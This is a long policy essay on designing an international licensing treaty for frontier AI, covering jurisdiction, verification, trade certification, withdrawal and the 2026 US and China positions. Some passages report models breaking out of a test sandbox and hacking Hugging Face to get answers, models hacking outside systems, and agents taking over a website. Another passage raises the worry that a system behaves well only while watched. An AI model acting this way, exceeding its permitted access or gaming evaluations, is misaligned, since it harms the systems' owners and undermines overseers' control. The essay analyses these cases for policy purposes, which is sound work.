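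If the treaty body has banned the research, Article VIII, paragraph 4, which prohibits helping with banned research, applies to all three states. Country A could not excuse itself because the experiments ran abroad. According to the notes to the article, this wording makes each state unambiguously responsible for preventing its part of the work.

Paragraph 4 tells states not to assist banned research, but does not require them to stop private companies from assisting it. Paragraph 3 requires states to prevent only the research itself. Country C could therefore argue that renting out chips is not research, and that a private data centre, not the state, rented them out. The drafters could close this gap by requiring each party to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from giving such help.

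Paragraph 4 also leaves out controlled research, which would need a licence. Each party must monitor the controlled research in its own jurisdiction, so three authorities might each hold a third of the records on Tarn, or each might assume that another was handling the case. A licensing treaty should therefore name a lead state, probably the one where the company's managers work, to license the whole project. Countries B and C would forbid anyone on their territory to take part without that licence. They could also refuse to recognise the licence if it fell below the treaty's minimum standards, as states can with foreign pilots' licences under the Chicago Convention.

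The researcher might also move to a country outside the treaty. *The Closing Window* warns that such moves would undermine research limits. A partial remedy would be to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires parties to apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere. Under a similar rule, if the researcher is a citizen of country B, that country could prosecute her for work she did abroad, provided that it found out and she came home.

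### States that license too easily

If one state takes the lead, Tarn has a reason to put its head office in the country whose authority is least strict. Shipowners have had a similar choice for decades. The law of the sea convention requires a state to control the ships that fly its flag and to have a "genuine link" with them. In practice, owners can register ships in countries where they have almost no other business. These flags of convenience offer lower taxes, cheaper crews and sometimes lax supervision. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage.

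In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that belonged to an American oil company, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. International law requires a genuine link between a ship and its flag state, but this has done little to stop owners from registering ships in countries they have little connection to. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement was meant to make flag states do their duty, not to let other states challenge a ship's registration.

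An AI treaty could assign a company to the country where most of its managers, staff and chips are, regardless of where it is registered. It could also let other parties refuse to recognise a licence from a state that does not supervise its developers.

### Open models and volunteer projects

Some AI work has no obvious licence holder, as with open models. *The Closing Window* puts the leading ones at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. A frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who could find every large data centre might still miss most of the places where people use the model.

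Volunteer projects may have no registered office in any country. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers from dozens of countries, released an open language model called BLOOM. Training it took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors' approval for a training run of that size. BigScience was not itself a company, though the company Hugging Face coordinated it. But the researchers trained BLOOM on a public supercomputer in France, so the French government could have demanded a licence.

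A treaty could require every such project to name a person or organisation as its applicant, and forbid data centres from serving projects that have not named one. That would not work if volunteers pooled their own computers over the internet. Each state would then have to deal with the volunteers on its territory, and would struggle to identify most of them.

### Non-parties and military laboratories

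Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, parties would first control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties, then impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Parties agree not to treat a justified protective action as aggression, but non-parties have not agreed to this. A strike on a non-party could start a war, and many international lawyers would doubt that self-defence covers attacking a data centre that has not yet harmed anyone.

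A government that cannot join the treaty because of its legal status could still agree to inspections separately. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join most treaties. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI.

*The Closing Window* says a few uncooperative states would be manageable as long as they do not acquire too many chips. It also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so a long public negotiation could make the treaty harder to enforce.

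States that join the treaty may be as hard to check as those that don't if their armed forces do AI research. The draft has no military exemption, and each state promises not to conduct banned research or oversized training runs itself. But it allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. A licence would add little here, because the defence ministry would be applying to its own government.

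If a state keeps inspectors out of a military laboratory, its rivals cannot tell whether it is hiding a forbidden project or ordinary military secrets. Satellite images, power supplies and chip purchases can reveal that a large data centre exists, but not what it computes. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI work would be harder to check than missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same chips can be used to plan supply routes one day and train a forbidden model the next.

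### What each check can show

Scher lists 28 ways to verify research limits or to make violations less likely. The main checks in his paper and in the draft agreement each miss different violations.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| National reports | What a state admits to having | What the state leaves out |
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | Where declared chips are and, with enough access, what they are doing | What undeclared chips are doing |
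| Interviews with researchers | Contradictions worth following up | That a consistent story is true |
| Employment tracking | That several specialists have left public work at about the same time | What a researcher does in her spare time |
| Embedded auditors | Whether a declared company keeps to the rules on its premises | What its staff do elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and perhaps where | That there is none, if nobody comes forward |
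| Challenge inspections | What is at a suspected site on the day | What is at sites nobody suspects |

Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips above the size limit, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. If another party questioned its compliance, the state would have to acknowledge the query within 36 hours and explain within five days. A false report carries some risk, because the discovery of a single undeclared cluster would prove the state had lied.

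*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the few factories that make them rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and leave cameras behind. To check how a site uses its chips, they could ask for a log of every job and rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They would then calculate whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden run.

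A site with 1,000 H100s can supply 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. The draft estimates that 16 H100s take about a week to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so a run of that size needs roughly 2,700 chip-hours. If inspectors account for 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours, the missing 21,600 would be enough for eight unapproved runs at the threshold. They would not be enough for a banned run at 10^24 FLOP, which would need about 270,000. Inspectors would therefore need almost perfect records to enforce the licensing threshold, though fairly rough ones would be enough to enforce the ban.

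Most of the technical methods need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart. They think physical access can often replace the missing technology, so a treaty signed soon would need more inspectors and more intrusive visits than one signed later.

Interviews need no new technology. The draft would have American and Chinese officials question people who have worked on restricted research or now work close to it. An official from the interviewee's home state may sit in to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers, but a researcher is unlikely to report her own government's secret laboratory in front of that official. Lie detectors would not solve this, because scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

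Employment records are more useful for tracking groups than individuals. Since relatively few people can advance frontier AI, *The Closing Window* suggests that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. States can also give researchers a reason to work openly. The International Science and Technology Center was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An AI treaty would also put some researchers out of a job, and paying them to do permitted research might prevent more violations than tracking them.

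Auditors could work full-time inside companies whose ordinary research is hard to tell from the forbidden kind. Scher suggests giving them an AI system that reads the company's code and reports only signs of restricted research, so that the auditors need not see trade secrets. The auditors would still have to make sure that the system had read all the code and that nobody had fooled it.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective sources for finding secret projects. The draft cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and requires parties to offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers and their families. States could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion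 since 2010. Scher and colleagues worry that some governments would see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

A tip-off could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that the state may not have declared. Under the draft, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Each one needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes challenge inspections harder to block, since they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop them, but no party has ever requested one.

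### A few people with ordinary computers

These checks work poorly against three friends with a few good graphics cards. No register lists their computers, no auditor checks their work, and inspectors don't know where to find them. If all three believe in the project, there may be nobody who would report it.

Scher calls clusters of up to about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". Clusters this small could still matter, because researchers can develop many new methods on a few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites on small experiments, catalogues 36 methods. Nine of them needed negligible computation, although some of those nine needed many chips at once. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

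Barnett's figures probably understate how much computation innovation took. He counted the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, leaving out failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. Among the methods that took a significant amount of computation, the amount also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continued, the typical new method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who could not get that many chips would look for methods that needed fewer.

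Scher considers secret data centres the harder problem overall, because he expects isolated researchers to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new paradigm. Even if small groups are the hardest to detect, the treaty could survive states missing many of them, provided their ideas are useless without a large training run. Missing one large secret data centre could be enough to defeat it. The difference between the two problems would be smaller if AI agents could do the research themselves.

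Inspectors could still catch some of these ideas later. A group that wanted to use its method in a large model would probably need a monitored data centre, where inspectors could review the training code and ask about any technique they did not recognise. This would not work for a method that was dangerous even at a small scale.

States have little experience monitoring algorithmic research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the practice is not widespread, partly because of doubts about whether officials could do it competently and without harming innovation. No government knows how to catch every small group, so a treaty body could not credibly promise to do so.

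### Certificates and trade

Identifying a lax licensing authority achieves little unless other states respond. European governments responded to lax ship registries by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports, and they have coordinated these inspections since 1982. They rank registries by how well their ships perform. Inspectors board ships from badly ranked registries more often and can detain any that are unsafe. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both flags of convenience, have spent years among the better performers, so such registries need not stay lax.

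Trager and colleagues want to limit trade with countries that lack a certificate, which would put similar pressure on those that license AI badly. They point out that the United States can bar a country's airlines if its safety oversight falls short of international standards, and that China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet those standards. They also cite a study that found treaties with trade measures much more likely to achieve their aims.

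Suppose country A's authority is tempted to approve a weak application from Tarn. If A could lose its certificate, its software exporters and chip importers would have reason to object. The pressure would be stronger if every certified country had to write the trade limits into its own law, as Trager and colleagues suggest. Once A lost its certificate, the limits would apply automatically unless other governments agreed to spare it.

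Those limits would be hard to enforce at the border, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a car part. Trager and colleagues describe how records track certified timber from forest to shop, which helps to distinguish approved goods from unapproved ones that look the same. Similar records for AI would have to cover a large part of world trade, so states would probably apply them only to AI services and a few kinds of product.

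Governments may also use the certificate to reward friends. In 2015 the US State Department raised Malaysia's rating in its yearly report on human trafficking. If the rating had stayed the same, a trade deal that included Malaysia could not have received fast-track approval in Congress. Reuters reported that the department's trafficking experts had opposed the change, though officials denied that trade had influenced it. An AI certificate would be worth far more than a trafficking rating, and a large economy could demand one as part of an unrelated bargain or try to deny one to a rival.

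Trager and colleagues would give seats on the certifying body's board to technical experts, civil society, and states with and without frontier AI. Publishing the audits, as the UN's aviation agency does with its reports on national safety oversight, would also help. If the board certified a country despite a bad audit, other governments could read the findings and restrict trade on their own.

### When limits loosen, or a state leaves

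*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly deal with withdrawal by a single state. For AI, Finke proposes a limit on training compute that states raise in steps as the risks come under control. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

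Under a licensing system, each increase in the limit would let developers apply to carry out some training runs that were previously banned. Before each increase, the authority would need enough staff to review the new applications. A fixed end date also has a drawback, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as they do.

Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he wants the parties to have time to stay ahead of an outsider who builds one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or permanently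 disable them.

If country A left the treaty, Tarn's licence would at first remain valid there, because it rests on A's own statute, which stays in force until parliament repeals it. But country B would soon forbid its resident to work on the project, country C would cut off Tarn's access to the chips, and A would probably lose its certificate. Under Finke's terms, Tarn could continue with chips in A, where the government would be free to relax the licence conditions. Under the terms proposed by Scher and colleagues, Tarn would have a valid licence but no large cluster to use. In both cases, it would keep its staff's knowledge and probably copies of its models.

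A government determined to build advanced AI might refuse to hand over its chips. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it stop. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or chips that work only while several states keep approving them. These would make withdrawal much less dangerous for everyone else. But Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Few governments would want to let a rival turn off their hospitals' AI systems.

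Governments can also cheat without leaving. No party has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years.

### Watching the researchers

Governments would learn a great deal about the people who work on AI from interviews, employment records and monitoring software. Scher warns that, without safeguards, officials could use these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk exists in democracies too. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against several academics over undisclosed links with China. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, and the department ended the campaign the next month.

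Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, but argue that having no agreement is more dangerous. Without one, they think a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

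This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it compares the whole agreement only with no agreement. States could instead license companies and monitor chips without tracking individuals. They would then be somewhat less likely to notice that a government had recruited experts for a secret project. Their chance of finding lone researchers would fall little, because employment records would mostly miss those people anyway.

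If states track people, they could record only changes of employer among those who have worked on restricted research, delete those records after a few years, and require a judge's approval for any further tracking. A Chinese scientist who had fled to Canada might have more to fear from an interview with Chinese officials than from any Canadian agency, so the treaty should also let her choose interviewers from another country.

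## Whether licensing is the right tool, and whether states would accept it

Inspections, secrecy orders and checks on researchers' careers are a high price to pay for a licensing system, so its supporters need to show that nothing milder would work. The case for a licensing treaty has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do too much harm to leave the matter to lawsuits afterwards.
2. A regulator can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work.
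3. The companies and people who need licences are few enough to supervise.
4. If one country required licences on its own, the work would move abroad.

Without the last premise, a national law would be enough.

### Harm that no company could pay for

The economist Steven Shavell compared legal liability with advance regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it caused, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. AI developers understand their models better than officials do, which favours liability. But they might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and that favours regulation.

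Suppose Tarn has assets of $1 billion, and its model has one chance in 1,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but Tarn cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 million. A safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would save society $500 million on average but save Tarn only $500,000. Tarn would have no financial reason to buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly.

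Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, tries to fix this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Developers would also have to carry insurance, which would give Tarn's insurer a financial reason to inspect it. But the punitive damages only help if small accidents come first, and no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. American nuclear operators still need a licence, even though they have had to carry insurance since 1957 and a shared fund brings the total cover to about $16 billion per accident.

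Other critics doubt that the harm would be so large. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to adapt, and that concentrating control of it could make society more fragile. Recent incidents don't settle the question. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models hacking outside systems during tests, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). These cases show that models can do harm their developers did not intend, but none came close to causing $1 trillion of damage, so the first premise depends on forecasts about more capable models.

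### What a regulator can judge

Current tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, so an authority would license some dangerous models and refuse some safe ones. Suppose that one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, and that the authority's tests catch 80 per cent of the dangerous models but also fail 10 per cent of the safe ones. These figures are invented and may overstate the tests' accuracy. The authority would decide 200 applications as follows.

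| | Dangerous models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 | 171 |
| Refused | 8 | 19 |

Licensing would cut the share of released models that are dangerous from one in 20 to about one in 87, although most of the models refused a license would be safe. That reduction is a big improvement if a dangerous model causes costly hacking, but far too small if one could kill everyone.

Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach a computer with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An authority that made Tarn test its model for hacking skills would also have to regulate the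 tests.

Supporters of licensing can reply that an inspector can check whether a model's computer is connected to the internet without understanding the model. In October 2026 around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). An authority could put most of this into a licence now. The second premise is therefore sound for security and containment, but not yet for deciding whether a finished model is safe to release.

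### A small group that will grow

The United States has only five to ten frontier companies, and an authority could supervise that many. But the group will grow as better methods let smaller developers match today's frontier. People can also use open models without any authority's approval. Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. A treaty could require licences from the companies that train the next such models, but it would come too late to restrict people who already have copies of the current ones.

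Licensing could be worthwhile even if it worked for only a few years. If it delayed the spread of models very good at hacking, software companies could use those models first to find and repair flaws in their own products. The delay would be worth much less if governments and companies did not use the extra time. So the third premise is true today, but the treaty's drafters should not assume that it will be true in ten years.

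### Whether one country could act alone

A country with a large market can regulate foreign companies without a treaty. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. If the United States required a licence to release a model there, a developer could not avoid the rule by moving abroad unless it gave up its American customers. A licence for training is easier to escape, because a developer could train a model abroad and then bring it back.

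Governments worry more about losing a lead than about losing companies. In September 2026, President Trump claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and said it was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If American companies trained two generations of models a year and had to stop for 60 days before each, they would lose about four months a year. China would then close a one-year lead in about three years if its companies never had to wait. But American companies might lose almost no time if officials reviewed each application while the company was still preparing its training run.

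More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed a statement that makes a similar point. They write that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

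The fourth premise is therefore strong for licences that would delay or stop work, but weak for those that mainly require good security. A government that wanted only security-focused licences could introduce them without waiting for other countries.

### Does licensing protect the leading companies?

In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, examine licensing alongside disclosure, registration and audits. They warn that any of these can fail to solve its intended problem, or can solve it at the expense of something else the public values. Licensing, for example, might make AI safer but concentrate control of it. They also doubt that a country needs a single AI regulator, since many agencies already deal with AI in their own fields. They would start with reports of harmful incidents and with outside audits under government oversight,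 so that officials could learn about the risks before choosing stronger rules.

Licences can enrich the people who already have them. New York capped its number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 some owners were selling theirs for more than $1 million. The cap caused this, because even a driver who met every standard could not get a new licence. An AI authority could avoid the problem by approving every qualified applicant, but not if it allowed only 30 laboratories or a single international one.

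Secret standards also favour large companies. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories objected to the government keeping the rules private. If Tarn's larger competitors know what a model must do to pass and Tarn does not, the rules will hold Tarn back, even if nobody intended that. Publishing the criteria would remove most of this advantage, but fixed costs would still burden small companies more.

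Some of the milder tools would have helped in 2026. The Star reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, and that company officials knew about this for weeks before it became public. A legal duty to report incidents would have dealt with that delay without requiring a licence.

Reports and audits, however, cannot by themselves stop a training run that looks too dangerous. Officials also need the power to forbid it. They could be allowed to halt particular runs, as with the court orders in Anthropic's draft bill, while everyone else remains free to go ahead. For most AI work, reporting duties and a power of this kind are probably better than licensing, because they cost less and do little to protect large companies. They are not enough for the few projects that could do irreversible harm before an official had read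 the report, and licensing is easiest to defend for those.

### Would any licence be safe?

Scher and colleagues think licensing would allow too much. They would not let anyone apply to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Nobody knows how to establish that a system more intelligent than its examiners has the goals its developer intended and isn't just behaving well while they watch. A licensing authority would therefore have to guess whether the system was safe, and might have no chance to correct a mistake.

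Scher and colleagues accept that with a halt, people would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also accept that inspections might leak secrets. They still prefer a halt to a race towards superintelligence.

A halt would also make it harder for companies to pressure individual officials. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, according to The National. An official who refused such a company permission to train its next model would face pressure from its lawyers, its investors and probably the president. If the law banned the work, the official could not grant an exception, although the company could still lobby to change the law.

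But a halt only postpones the difficult judgement. Scher and colleagues want it to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, and somebody would have to decide when that had become possible. The extra years would help only if researchers used them to learn how to check such systems. A halt would also still need licensing, because inspectors would have to approve some smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues' draft also bans runs like Tarn's, although developers have already released many models above its limit without anyone building superintelligence.

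Supporters of licensing can argue that if each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, regulators could use what they had learned about the old one to judge the new one. This is reasonable for small steps, but it would fail if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly and without anyone understanding the changes. OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It stated in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it unless they could do so safely and keep human control, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

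A treaty could combine the two approaches by licensing training runs that go a little beyond existing models and refusing every application to let AI systems develop their successors without human control. Scher and colleagues would probably object that nobody can tell in advance which steps are small. They may be right, in which case the treaty should require a longer gap between steps, so that examiners have time to find out whether the last one was small.

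### The leaders' call

No government has yet proposed such a treaty. On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its first signatories included 22 political leaders, among them those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore and the president of the European Commission (Hindustan Times, 2026). The signatories want developers to test advanced models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. By 30 October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026).

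The signatories do not ask for licences. A compulsory test works like a licence only if a developer must pass it before going ahead, and an institution that convenes governments could not refuse anyone permission. The call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. Not all the signatories seem to want new rules for themselves. According to Report, the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters less than three weeks after the launch that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems.

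The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The American and Chinese absences matter most. The Indian Express considers those two countries the only ones with genuine frontier capability, and if that is right, nearly every company that needed a licence for frontier work would be in a country whose leader did not sign.

The other governments could still restrict access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, whose commentary PYMNTS summarises, suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members jointly exclude companies that have not passed safety tests and independent audits. This resembles jurisdictional certification, except that the countries would check companies instead of governments. Tarn would then need approval to sell its model in those countries, but not to train it. LaForge and Orr hope that these governments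 will agree on a common plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

### The United States and China

The American government has rejected any centralised international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, did so at the UN Security Council in September 2026, as he had a year earlier. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)).

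The Trump administration is less opposed to control by American officials than by an international body, as its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June showed. It would therefore be more likely to accept a treaty that left every licensing decision to national authorities than one that gave the decision to an international body, though Trump seems to have ruled out both.

A more sympathetic president would still need two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. An agreement that relied on existing law would not need a two-thirds vote, but American agencies lack the power to run a full licensing system, so Congress would still have to pass a law.

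China takes nearly the opposite position on international institutions. The Indian Express reports that its government regulates AI tightly at home, wants the UN at the centre of global rules and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But a licensing treaty between rivals would need inspections, and China's support for a UN body does not mean it would accept them.

After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House promised the next exchange by November, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The emergency mechanism was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super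 intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after Trump and President Xi Jinping met on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that, according to China's state news agency, Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions licences or limits on training. Shared test methods would help a later licensing treaty, because two authorities that measured models differently could not check each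 other's decisions. But inspectors would also need Trump to open up American AI development, and in September, speaking of the American lead, he said he was "not looking to open it up".

International talks can take years to produce rules. A UN group on the security of computer networks first met in 2004 and didn't produce its 11 norms for how states should behave until 2015. The Indian Express points out that the norms are still voluntary.

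Meanwhile, the United States is building a separate group of partners. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which it signed with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, including software and knowledge as well as goods. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

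The San Francisco Declaration aims to protect AI from outsiders and does not commit any signatory to license its own developers. But countries that jointly control who may receive chips and software could later make safety rules a condition of membership. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have signed both this declaration and the leaders' call, so they might suggest this. China would probably resist. VOA reported that its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing closed and exclusive groups in AI.

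### The companies

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, which adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

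The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". An analysis on Mondaq notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require companies to publish the audits and names no agency to supervise compliance. A company may choose and pay its own auditor. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Tarn had signed and its auditor had found a serious danger, Tarn could have kept training without breaking any law.

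OpenAI's position has changed more than most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed using the government's AI testing centre to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

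OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* on 21 September, the day of the leaders' call. In it, the company asks for common measurements, common rules for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together. OpenAI added that these standards would not automatically create licensing, compulsory review before release or a need for approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

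This change weakens the suspicion that licensing is a scheme by the largest companies to keep out competitors, since one of them has stopped asking for it. The suspicion remains, though, because a company that helps to write voluntary standards may gain a similar advantage without having to obey a regulator. OpenAI still wants some international control. In June it called for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, Gizmodo reported. In July Altman named as models the International Atomic Energy Agency and global aviation rules, which require pilots to have licences, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

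OpenAI has also promised to promote common international ways of deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Slowing development would require someone with the power to make an unwilling company wait. The agency Altman described in 2023 would have had that power, and OpenAI's word "automatically" does not rule out such a power. If governments agreed on how to measure dangerous capabilities, any of them could write those measurements into a licensing law, and a treaty could later oblige the others to do the same.
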